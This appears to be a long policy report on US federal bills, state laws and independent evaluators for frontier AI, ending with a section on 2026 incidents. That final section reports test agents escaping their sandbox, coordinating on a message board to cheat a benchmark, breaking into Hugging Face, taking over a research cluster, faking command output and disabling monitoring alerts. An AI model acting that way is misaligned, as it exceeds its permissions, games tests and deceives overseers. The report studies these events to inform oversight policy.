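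Trahan's revision may go forward without Obernolte. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, it would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. It still contains no binding federal safety standards.

### Approval before release

The MONITOR Act would reverse the default by barring companies from releasing an advanced model without approval. In a news release carried by Targeted News Service, Schiff promises oversight of the "most advanced" and "most dangerous" AI development. Like FRONTIER, the bill relies on independent organisations to do the checking.

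The difference would matter most when test results are unclear. METR, for example, got time horizons of 11, 71 and 270 hours from one set of attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol. Commerce would have struggled to argue under FRONTIER that such figures showed an imminent catastrophe, while the regulator under MONITOR could wait on the grounds that nobody yet knew how capable the model was.

Licensing is therefore the best protection here against a regulator's own overconfidence, provided the regulator refuses licenses when the evidence is poor. It is also the approach most likely to mislead everyone else, because customers and courts give far more weight to a federal approval than to a company's report, even when the tests behind the approval were weak. The regulator could reduce this problem by publishing with each approval the dangers it tested for, the number of trials and the abilities it could not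 rule out.

Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic representative from Washington state, has gone further in a framework for a National AI Charter Act. Companies would have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Executives would sign quarterly safety certifications under penalty of perjury, which might make them more careful about what they claim. No test can fully demonstrate that a general-purpose model is safe, so officials would have to decide how much evidence was enough.

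### Rules that work even if the tests fail

Under the SAFE AI Act draft, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. Models would have to meet safety standards that the government sets, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. If the final text matches this description, the Secretary could act on a suspicion that the tests had neither confirmed nor removed. (Senator Mark Warner has used the same name for a different proposal, in which NIST would lead the testing.)

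The draft's other provisions may do more to prevent false confidence, because they would work even if every test missed the danger. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a company whose models passed every test could still have to pay for the damage. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities, or how much goes into developing them. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research.

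A speed limit would also give testers a better chance of catching a model between a warning sign and the danger itself, the gap that worried Barnett and Thiergart.

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three Commerce bills, but they criticise its timetable. The Secretary's emergency powers to halt models would take effect almost at once, but most other measures only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in April 2027, most of its rules would begin in October 2028.

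### Asking a judge

Anthropic's draft would make the largest developers test their models for serious risks, and registered outside evaluators would review them regularly. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts. Commerce would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to block the model, and could do so only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

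No other federal agency could suspend a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. The export law may be an example, because if Commerce had to go to court first, it could no longer quickly do what Lieu's office says it did to Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

Involving a judge could help prevent an administration from using a safety power to punish a company it has quarrelled with, because a court can demand evidence. But Commerce would have to prove a near-term disaster, and much of its evidence would have to come from tests that rarely settle the question either way. If the judge found the proof too weak, the model would stay on sale with a court ruling in its favour. Baker Botts points out that none of the incidents that leading laboratories have disclosed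 caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed going further, with mandatory risk assessments before companies train an advanced model or use it internally, and independent testing backed by government power to block unsafe models. He also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded by pointing to the ban on superintelligent AI that he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed. A ban doesn't rely on a clean test result, though officials might still need tests to decide which systems it covers.

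### When the government misses its deadline

A release can be lawful for reasons that have little to do with safety. A 2025 bill would have required developers to join an Energy Department testing programme and barred them from deploying a model without complying, with penalties of at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department would have tested models with attacks at least as strong as those it expected from real attackers. But if complying meant only taking part, a lawful release would have shown only that the developer had taken the tests. Under the American AI Security Act, a release might be lawful only because the government ran out of time.

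Under the procedure MeriTalk describes, a developer that wants to release a covered model or has substantially modified one gives the NSA access to the model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA has 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer must generally carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. If the government does not finish the review in time, the developer may deploy the model without waiting for it.

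Someone who sees the model on sale therefore cannot tell whether the NSA found no problem, found problems that the developer then fixed, or never finished its review. How much this matters depends on how often reviews run late, and for which models.

Suppose developers submit 100 models, 20 of which have a serious danger of the kind the NSA looks for. Suppose also that a completed review finds four out of five such dangers, developers fix whatever the NSA finds, and all 100 models then go on sale.

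| | Every review finishes | Half run late, at random | Reviews of dangerous models run late more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models released without a finished review | 0 | 50 | 38 |
| Dangerous models on sale, out of 100 | 4 | 12 | 15 |
| Chance that a reviewed model is dangerous | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| Chance that an unreviewed model is dangerous | – | 20% | 37% |

*Illustrative figures. In the last column, reviews run late for 14 of the 20 dangerous models and 24 of the 80 others.*

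If every review finishes, the NSA cuts the number of dangerous models on sale from 20 to 4, and an observer is right to feel safer. If a random half of the reviews run late, 12 dangerous models are on sale, and a model without a finished review is as likely to be dangerous as it was before the review. An observer who doesn't know which reviews the NSA finished should put the chance at 12% for each model. Someone who assumes that the NSA cleared everything on sale would put it at 4%, and that underestimate is false confidence.

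The last column is the most worrying and probably the most realistic. Reviewers need longer when they keep finding things to investigate, and the most capable models are the hardest to measure. A missed deadline would then be a bad sign about the model, but the law would treat it the same as a clean result.

Even a finished review would support only a limited conclusion. According to MeriTalk, the NSA would look at weapons and cyber threats, so a review that raised no concerns would not show whether a model might deceive its users or escape its developer's control. The review also takes place before a model is released, not before its developer uses it internally.

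Without the deadline, an understaffed agency could in effect ban a model by never reviewing it, and so could an administration that disliked the company. American merger law has a similar deadline. Companies planning a large merger must notify the antitrust agencies and wait, usually for 30 days. If the agencies do nothing, the companies may go ahead, but the law expressly lets the agencies challenge the merger later, so the end of the waiting period does not mean that the agencies have found the merger harmless.

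Congress could write the same understanding into the AI bill. The NSA could publish whether it had finished reviewing each covered model, without revealing what it found. Developers that released a model after a missed deadline could be required to say so, and the NSA could keep its access and finish the review. The 30-day clock could start only once the developer had handed over everything the NSA needed, so that slow paperwork did not use up the review time. None of this would let officials delay a release for longer than the bill already allows.

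### What the new Congress inherits

Lieu's own bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident. His office cites OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face as a reason for the bill, but the bill's definitions leave that breach out. A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

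Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the session ends. Any bill that has not passed by January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump can veto what they pass, and he has objected to anything that might hinder the industry.

Sponsors have also changed their positions on overriding state AI laws. The July version of FRONTIER would have barred states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but Trahan's revision would override only weaker state laws. Neither MONITOR nor SAFE would override stronger ones. Anthropic's draft would still displace some state rules on outside evaluation. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models, imposed a duty of care on developers and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill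 would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Until Congress passes one of these bills, the binding American rules on frontier models come mainly from states such as California.

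## State laws and the evaluators they rely on

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers test their largest AI models and barred them from releasing dangerous ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, warning of a "false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which requires companies to write and follow their own safety plans. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws, and in September 2026 California added two laws about the auditors who check AI companies' work.

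### The bill that required tests

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached Newsom covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that included a testing procedure. The developer also had to take reasonable care to find out whether the model posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling a critical harm, such as a biological weapon attack that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage.

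Developers also had to explain in the protocol how the tests accounted for later changes to the model, including further training, access to tools and the removal of safeguards. They would have struggled to defend a test like the first one of GPT-4 Turbo's hacking skill, in which the model could not run the program it was attacking.

Before releasing the model, or using it internally for anything except training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or enable a critical harm. The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. From 2026 it would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance, give the auditor access to unredacted documents, and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report.

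Developers would have been barred from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban depended on the risk itself, so a developer could have broken the law even if all its tests had come back clean. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol and how faithfully it had followed it, but neither would have been decisive. Each year the chief technology officer or someone more senior would have signed a statement that assessed, among other things, the risk that the protocol might not be enough. A few months later, Barnett and Thiergart made a similar proposal, that developers publish the assumptions behind their tests.

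The bill's weak point was that it did not define "unreasonable". Developers would not have needed official approval for a release, so they would have been the first to judge what was unreasonable, using their own tests. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a developer, but would have needed evidence that the developer had judged wrongly.

### What Newsom's warning was about

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He feared that people would feel protected because the state was watching the big models, while the harm came from a model outside the law. His phrase also sounds like a different complaint, that testing makes models look safer than anyone knows them to be. Testing more models would answer his objection but not that one.

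Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to the most basic functions of a large system. He did not criticise the tests. He wrote that California must adopt safety protocols, and he looked to the federal AI Safety Institute for guidance on national security risks. The veto is therefore poor evidence that testing laws create false confidence, at least in the sense that critics of testing mean.

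His objection has some force. President Biden's executive order had set a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, for the same reason. But the objection applies just as well to SB 53, which Newsom signed the next year. The law keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and requires a safety plan only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The legislature conceded in the law's findings that models from smaller companies might pose a catastrophic risk in the future, which might then require another law. From 2027 the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

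### SB 53 and the company's own plan

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to develop a policy for frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). SB 53 drew on the group's principles and moved from prescribed duties towards disclosure. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

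The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, and the risks of using its models internally. The law does not specify what that approach should be. A company could set a threshold that no current model would reach, or explain that it rarely uses outside assessors, and still have described its approach.

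| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Required before internal use and release, under a procedure written before training | Whatever the company's own framework provides for |
| Outside check | Annual audit | None required, but the company must disclose how far it involved outside evaluators |
| After a bad result | No use or release if the risk is unreasonable | The company does what its framework commits it to |
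| After a clean result | The ban still applies if the risk is in fact unreasonable | No official finding, and a ban on misleading claims about catastrophic risk |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, or 30% for a repeat, where a violation causes harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

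*Compiled from California Legislature and AGORA.*

SB 1047 set when a developer had to assess its model, while SB 53 leaves the timing to the company. Under SB 53, a company breaks the law if it releases a model in breach of its own framework, so a strict framework carries more legal risk than a vague one. The company may also rewrite its framework, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Journalists and rivals can compare versions, which puts some pressure on a company that keeps lowering its standards. The $1 million fine adds little pressure, since it is only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million, the smallest that needs a framework.

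A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results before or when it releases a new model. It must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part, though the law doesn't require it to use any. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The public does not see these summaries, because the law exempts them from public records requests.

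One provision addresses false confidence directly by barring developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. For example, if a company told customers that tests had proved its model could not help anyone make a biological weapon, when it had run only a short quiz, the attorney general could seek a fine. But the provision does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and the careful wording of most company reports ("we found no evidence that...") is usually true. Readers can still draw too strong a conclusion from these modest claims.

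The incident rules also may not require a developer to report an agent that escapes and breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The escape could still be reportable if the model deceived its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception materially increased catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to bring out the behaviour.

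### The case for trusting first

*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), defends SB 53 without claiming that it proves any model safe. The report argues that policymakers risk locking in rules that don't work if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait, and that SB 53 produces evidence in the meantime. Because companies know the most about their models, the state lets them design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence behind those practices, and government bodies check what they say.

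The report calls the law a "critical first step" and expects that California will also need more people who can evaluate models, better information about serious incidents, and a response to AI systems that improve themselves. This is a reasonable defence of a disclosure law, since officials are not falsely confident if they treat a disclosure as the company's own account.

The checking is the weaker half so far. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports, but it has no power to test a model or order an audit. The company's own staff may be the state's best means of finding out that a report is wrong. The law bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing risk who tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns.

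### New York and Illinois

Singer and colleagues describe the laws of New York and Illinois as similar frameworks that SB 53 inspired. Lawmakers amended New York's law, the RAISE Act, before its starting date, which Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026) gives as 1 January 2027. Like California's law, the act has as its main safety requirement that a company publish a plan and follow it, so a clean test result has no official standing in New York either.

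Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028. An annual audit cannot serve as a test before release. METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September, so an auditor who came once a year would have reached at least one of them only after its release. A yearly audit can usefully check whether a company does what it has said it will do, but people may mistake the result for an assessment of its models.

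### What a verified company gains

Newsom signed two California laws on auditors on 9 September 2026, and neither requires a company to undergo an audit. One of them, SB 813, sets up a system for designating "independent verification organisations", auditors whom the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers need not engage such an organisation or undergo an audit to develop, release or operate a model in California.

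The main incentive to volunteer used to be protection from lawsuits. SB 813 began as a proposal from Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private verification of AI, and its first version offered certified companies a lot of that protection. To see how the protection changed between drafts, suppose a certified AI system runs a building's heating, a fault in it starts a fire, and an injured tenant sues the developer for carelessness.

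Under the draft of March 2025, certification was a complete defence unless the developer's misconduct was intentional, so the tenant would have lost even with good evidence of carelessness. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) objected that such immunity relieves companies of the duty to take care and leaves injured people to bear the cost. A private body's finding before the accident would have overridden what the accident revealed, which is about as much legal force as a clean result can have.

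By May the draft offered a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The court would have assumed that the developer had been careful unless the tenant's evidence showed otherwise. The bill did not pass that year. In October 2025 Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios that a new version would change the type of legal protection (*Bill spotlight*, 2025).

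The final law offers neither the defence nor the presumption. If an audit followed a standard identified under the law, that fact is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. In the example, the developer could show the court its audit, the tenant could argue that the auditors had missed the fault, and the court would weigh both. The law also does not make a company liable merely for failing to meet a standard.

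This is roughly the right weight to give an audit, since courts can examine what the auditors did. The law also requires the agency to state prominently on its website that publishing criteria does not mean the state recommends or endorses any AI system. But customers are more likely to see a company's claim that a state-designated organisation has assessed its model than this disclaimer.

Politicians can encourage the misreading too. Sen. McNerney's office titled its announcement *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, and someone who read only that headline would expect the state to assess AI systems. The law lets companies voluntarily commission assessments from organisations that the state may not designate until 2028.

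The second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that it includes standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Under a 2025 draft analysed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, auditors had to enrol before carrying out any audit required by state statute. But in July 2026 no California law required an independent AI audit, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). If the final wording kept the draft's requirement, the registry will have little effect until the legislature requires such audits. It may still be sensible to set standards for auditors before requiring companies to hire them, since companies would otherwise have to use whoever was available.

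### Who pays the evaluator

Under early drafts of SB 813, certifiers would have audited their own independence and reported the findings to the attorney general, who could not have changed their plans for certifying companies. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Fathom estimated that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were qualified to certify AI systems. The final law better protects independence by requiring the agency to consider whether an organisation manages its conflicts of interest and is operationally independent of the company it assesses. The company may still pay for the assessment at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

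That condition rules out the crudest kind of corruption, but it doesn't remove the evaluator's hope of being hired again. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member behind AB 1405, said evaluators had told her they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. An evaluator who thinks this way could choose milder words or leave out a doubtful finding without falsifying anything.

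Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares AI audits with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She thinks companies and governments should pay into a common fund that hires the evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. An evaluator's income would then no longer depend on the company it evaluates. The fund would not by itself improve evaluators' access, which they often value more than money.

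METR, for example, takes no payment from AI companies or their staff apart from free use of their products, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. But it has disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models encourage it to stay on good terms with the companies. It also shares a research centre with some of their employees, and some of its staff have close personal relationships with people who work there. METR deserves credit for publishing this, since readers can allow for a conflict they know about. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with those they assess. The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide.

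The companies' power also affects how much time evaluators get. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, which tests what models know about biology, five business days with Astra before its release. SecureBio cut back its plans and got four. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the abilities of AI systems, said outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Even if the tester is honest, finding no problems in four days is weak evidence that a model is safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms, and that this will change only if the law requires outside evaluation and specifies how extensive it must be.

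Anthropic has proposed stricter terms for a federal law. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, evaluators would have no financial interest in the developer, see its risk report without redactions, and publish their own review of it, with no limits on what they wrote except to protect confidential information. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would place evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's. Accenture also works with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. Earning money from that work arguably gives Accenture a financial interest in Anthropic, which Anthropic's proposal would rule out.

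### OpenAI's embedded assessors

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. In November OpenAI named four organisations as its first embedded assessors. It said the scheme also supported its commitments under the White House accord, which calls for each company to hire an external auditor by the end of the year.

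| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| METR | Two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss after the main stage of training, and how to improve them |
| Goodfire | Analysing models during training to find faults and check alignment |

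*Compiled from ITPro.*

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that, depending on the task, assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems, internal documents and versions of a model from different points in training, and may talk to the staff responsible. Outside testers usually get much less access. Apollo had only three days with Astra before its release. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said it would need deep access to judge better-behaved models, and OpenAI has now given it some.

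Critics compared the scheme with Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of them seemed able to talk to employees at all. Apollo said that OpenAI approves in advance which employees its assessors may talk to freely. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages, where an assessor might learn of staff concerns that have not been reported.

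The restriction on conversations is probably the more serious of the two. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that giving auditors a million documents is no better than giving them none, and that they need access to people. An employee with doubts about a test knows which document matters. SB 53 doesn't solve this problem, because it protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, and its list of recipients doesn't include outside assessors.

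OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors may ask to talk to other employees and have a way to get company statements about things they have learned informally. Such statements matter because OpenAI removes confidential information before the assessors publish. Tomek Korbak was unpersuaded. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigations of the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI had fired him and two other employees who worked on safety. He wrote that the September promise was "just an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Korbak may have a grievance over his dismissal, but his complaint largely holds up against the access that OpenAI and Apollo describe.

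The scheme also covers less than its name implies. All four tasks concern how models behave and how well OpenAI checks this. As ITPro describes them, none includes testing whether a model can help make a weapon or attack a computer network, and none of the four organisations has to judge OpenAI's safety practice as a whole. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its work resembles consulting more than auditing, although it will publish its findings. If OpenAI said that four independent organisations had assessed its safety, that would be true, but most people would think the assessments were broader than they were.

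Some critics think the assessors may have too much contact with the company. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that putting auditors among the staff was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo wants auditors to have access to people at the company, but also worries that they will befriend employees at staff drinks and then find it hard to criticise them. It is difficult to give auditors both access and distance, though rotating them might help. A legal right to publish would help more, because friendship matters less when the auditor doesn't need the company's consent to publish.

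Working inside the company can also affect how models respond to an assessor. In August 2026 Transluce reported that models respond differently depending on who they take the user to be, and that they tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously. The effects were small on average, but an assessor who tests a model through a staff account may see slightly better behaviour than the public does. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do.

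### What an audit can find that a test cannot

Despite these problems, auditing a company has an advantage over testing its model. To show that a model would never misbehave, a tester has to rule out failures that may be rare or hidden. An auditor can ask whether the company would notice a failure, whether its monitoring works, whether staff follow the safety plan when a release is late, and whether anyone on the safety team has the authority to stop a release. An outsider can answer these questions in weeks.

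Auditors can measure some of the answers with the same statistics that give such weak results for models. Suppose an auditor plants 300 records of known misbehaviour among a company's logs, and the monitoring system catches all of them. By the rule of three, the auditor can be 95% confident that the system misses fewer than 1% of such cases. Unlike a tester who gets a clean result from a model, the auditor knows that there was misbehaviour to find. The auditor still can't be sure that real misbehaviour would look like the planted kind.

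SB 1047 would have required auditors to assess a developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real power. In a set of guidelines for policymakers, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues go further and say that audits should examine the incentives inside AI companies as well as the technology. If an auditor learned that managers' bonuses depended on release dates, for example, they would have a reason to question the company's clean results that they couldn't have found by testing the model.

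It is less clear whether the law should make such audits compulsory. O'Shaughnessy told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they need an assessment only to meet a legal requirement, and that assessors then find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries that without strong legal requirements, companies will test only for show, to reassure the public. Both concerns can be valid. A law that requires "an audit" without saying what the auditor must examine encourages companies to buy the cheapest one. A law that named the controls to check, guaranteed access to staff and let the auditor publish would be harder to satisfy with a superficial audit.

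In a Carnegie survey in spring 2026, about three in four Californians said the government should require testing of advanced models. That autumn, Newsom asked a panel of experts to recommend by November whether the companies developing the most powerful systems should have to accept embedded evaluators, and whether the state should define an adequate audit. Until the state does, a company and its auditor can decide between themselves what "independently audited" means.

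## The 2026 incidents during testing, and a release that tests stopped

Most testing rules are strictest just before a developer releases a model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers during a safety test, and OpenAI had never planned to release the model that carried out most of the attack.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 hard tasks in which an agent (a copy of a model working on its own with software tools) has to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. To measure the models' full ability, the company switched off the filters that stop customers from using the models for hacking. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated". The agents still reached the internet, and from 11 July they broke into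 Hugging Face, which they guessed might hold the answers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) attributes most of the attack to what the company calls Internal Model 1, a research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. It also gives dates for what the agents did and what people noticed.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note for other agents during a training run | |
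| Late May | One reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw the notes and the internet access |
| 4–5 July | Their heavy activity caused an outage | OpenAI's security team opened an incident, repaired the system and let testing resume |
| 8 July | They set up a new message board and got back onto the internet | |
| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
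| 19 July | They gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion and said so publicly |

*Compiled from OpenAI.*

OpenAI had about six weeks of warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The staff who dealt with the July outage did not know what the message board meant, and they wiped it only as a side effect of their repairs.

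Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a firm that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI afterwards and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had tested in June, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

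The agents were trying to pass a test of 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them before the incident, and some of those may have no known solution. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from this group. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks. But after reading a paper about ExploitGym, they expected the scoring program to also check whether they had earned the answers honestly. Many agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days to fool this check, which OpenAI's version didn't include.

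Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Another paused because it judged the attack unauthorised, then continued after a fellow agent posted "GO" on the board. This makes it hard to rate a model's propensity to misbehave with a single number, since copies of the same model behaved well or badly depending partly on what other copies had written.

The investigators also found that in more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent had faked output to make it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. The fakes they saw were crude trials, and the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Still, a regulator who reads test results assumes that the test record is accurate, and some of these agents were trying out ways to change it.

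### A model that no release test would have covered

METR had made the general objection in January 2025, when it published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. It argued that a model can cause harm while a company is training it, testing it or using it internally, and that a test before public release does not cover any of these. Pre-release tests suit products like cars, which mostly endanger the public after they are sold. A capable AI agent can do damage from the day its developer connects it to other computers.

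Internal Model 1 fits the objection better than METR could have expected, because a release test would never have applied to it. OpenAI says that in May and June it was training several research models it didn't intend to release, and the agents first learned to leave one another messages during that training. On 28 July the company reported that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to its own researchers. It did this because of the incident, and a law about releases would have given it no reason to do so earlier.

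A legislature could require testing earlier, before internal use, as some federal bills would. That would help with models that staff use every day, but it would not have helped much at Hugging Face, because the agents were already in a test when they broke out. Whoever runs the first serious hacking test on a new model has no earlier hacking results to show whether the test is safe to run.

Defenders of testing can fairly reply that evaluation does not have to wait for a formal test. OpenAI reviewed the records of a training run that contributed to Internal Model 1 and found that, as training went on, agents probed forbidden parts of their environment and sent each other unauthorised messages more and more often. Anyone measuring those rates in June would have had good reason to delay ExploitGym. So the objection counts against a law that requires testing only at release, but much less against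 one that requires developers to monitor for such behaviour throughout training.

On 30 July Anthropic also disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Anthropic's case differs from OpenAI's because some of these models were already on sale or close to it. A release test might have covered them, but the harm happened during testing.

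ITPro traced misconfigurations behind incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to one testing firm, Irregular. Outside testers may resolve a developer's conflict of interest, as policymakers usually expect, but a few specialist firms do much of this work, so an error in one firm's set-up can affect several developers at once.

The UK's AI Security Institute logged 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. Since one run can include several such actions, they occurred in at most 16% of runs. Testers can catch failures this common in a modest number of runs, but not the rarest ones. Testers who give agents real tools should also expect them to overstep, and design the test environment accordingly.

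Ordinary internal use carries the same kind of risk, even when no outside customers are involved. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California's attorney general has cited an early October report in which OpenAI said that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

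### The cost of removing safeguards

Testers have to remove a model's safeguards to see its full ability. OpenAI did so with ExploitGym, which left a capable model working without the protections that customers' versions have.

After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. These protections benefit the public, who use the protected version, but they also make the problem harder to find by testing that version. If the unprotected model attacked infrastructure in 10% of runs and the protected one in 0.1%, testers would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing an attack by the unprotected model, and about 3,000 to have the same chance with the protected one.

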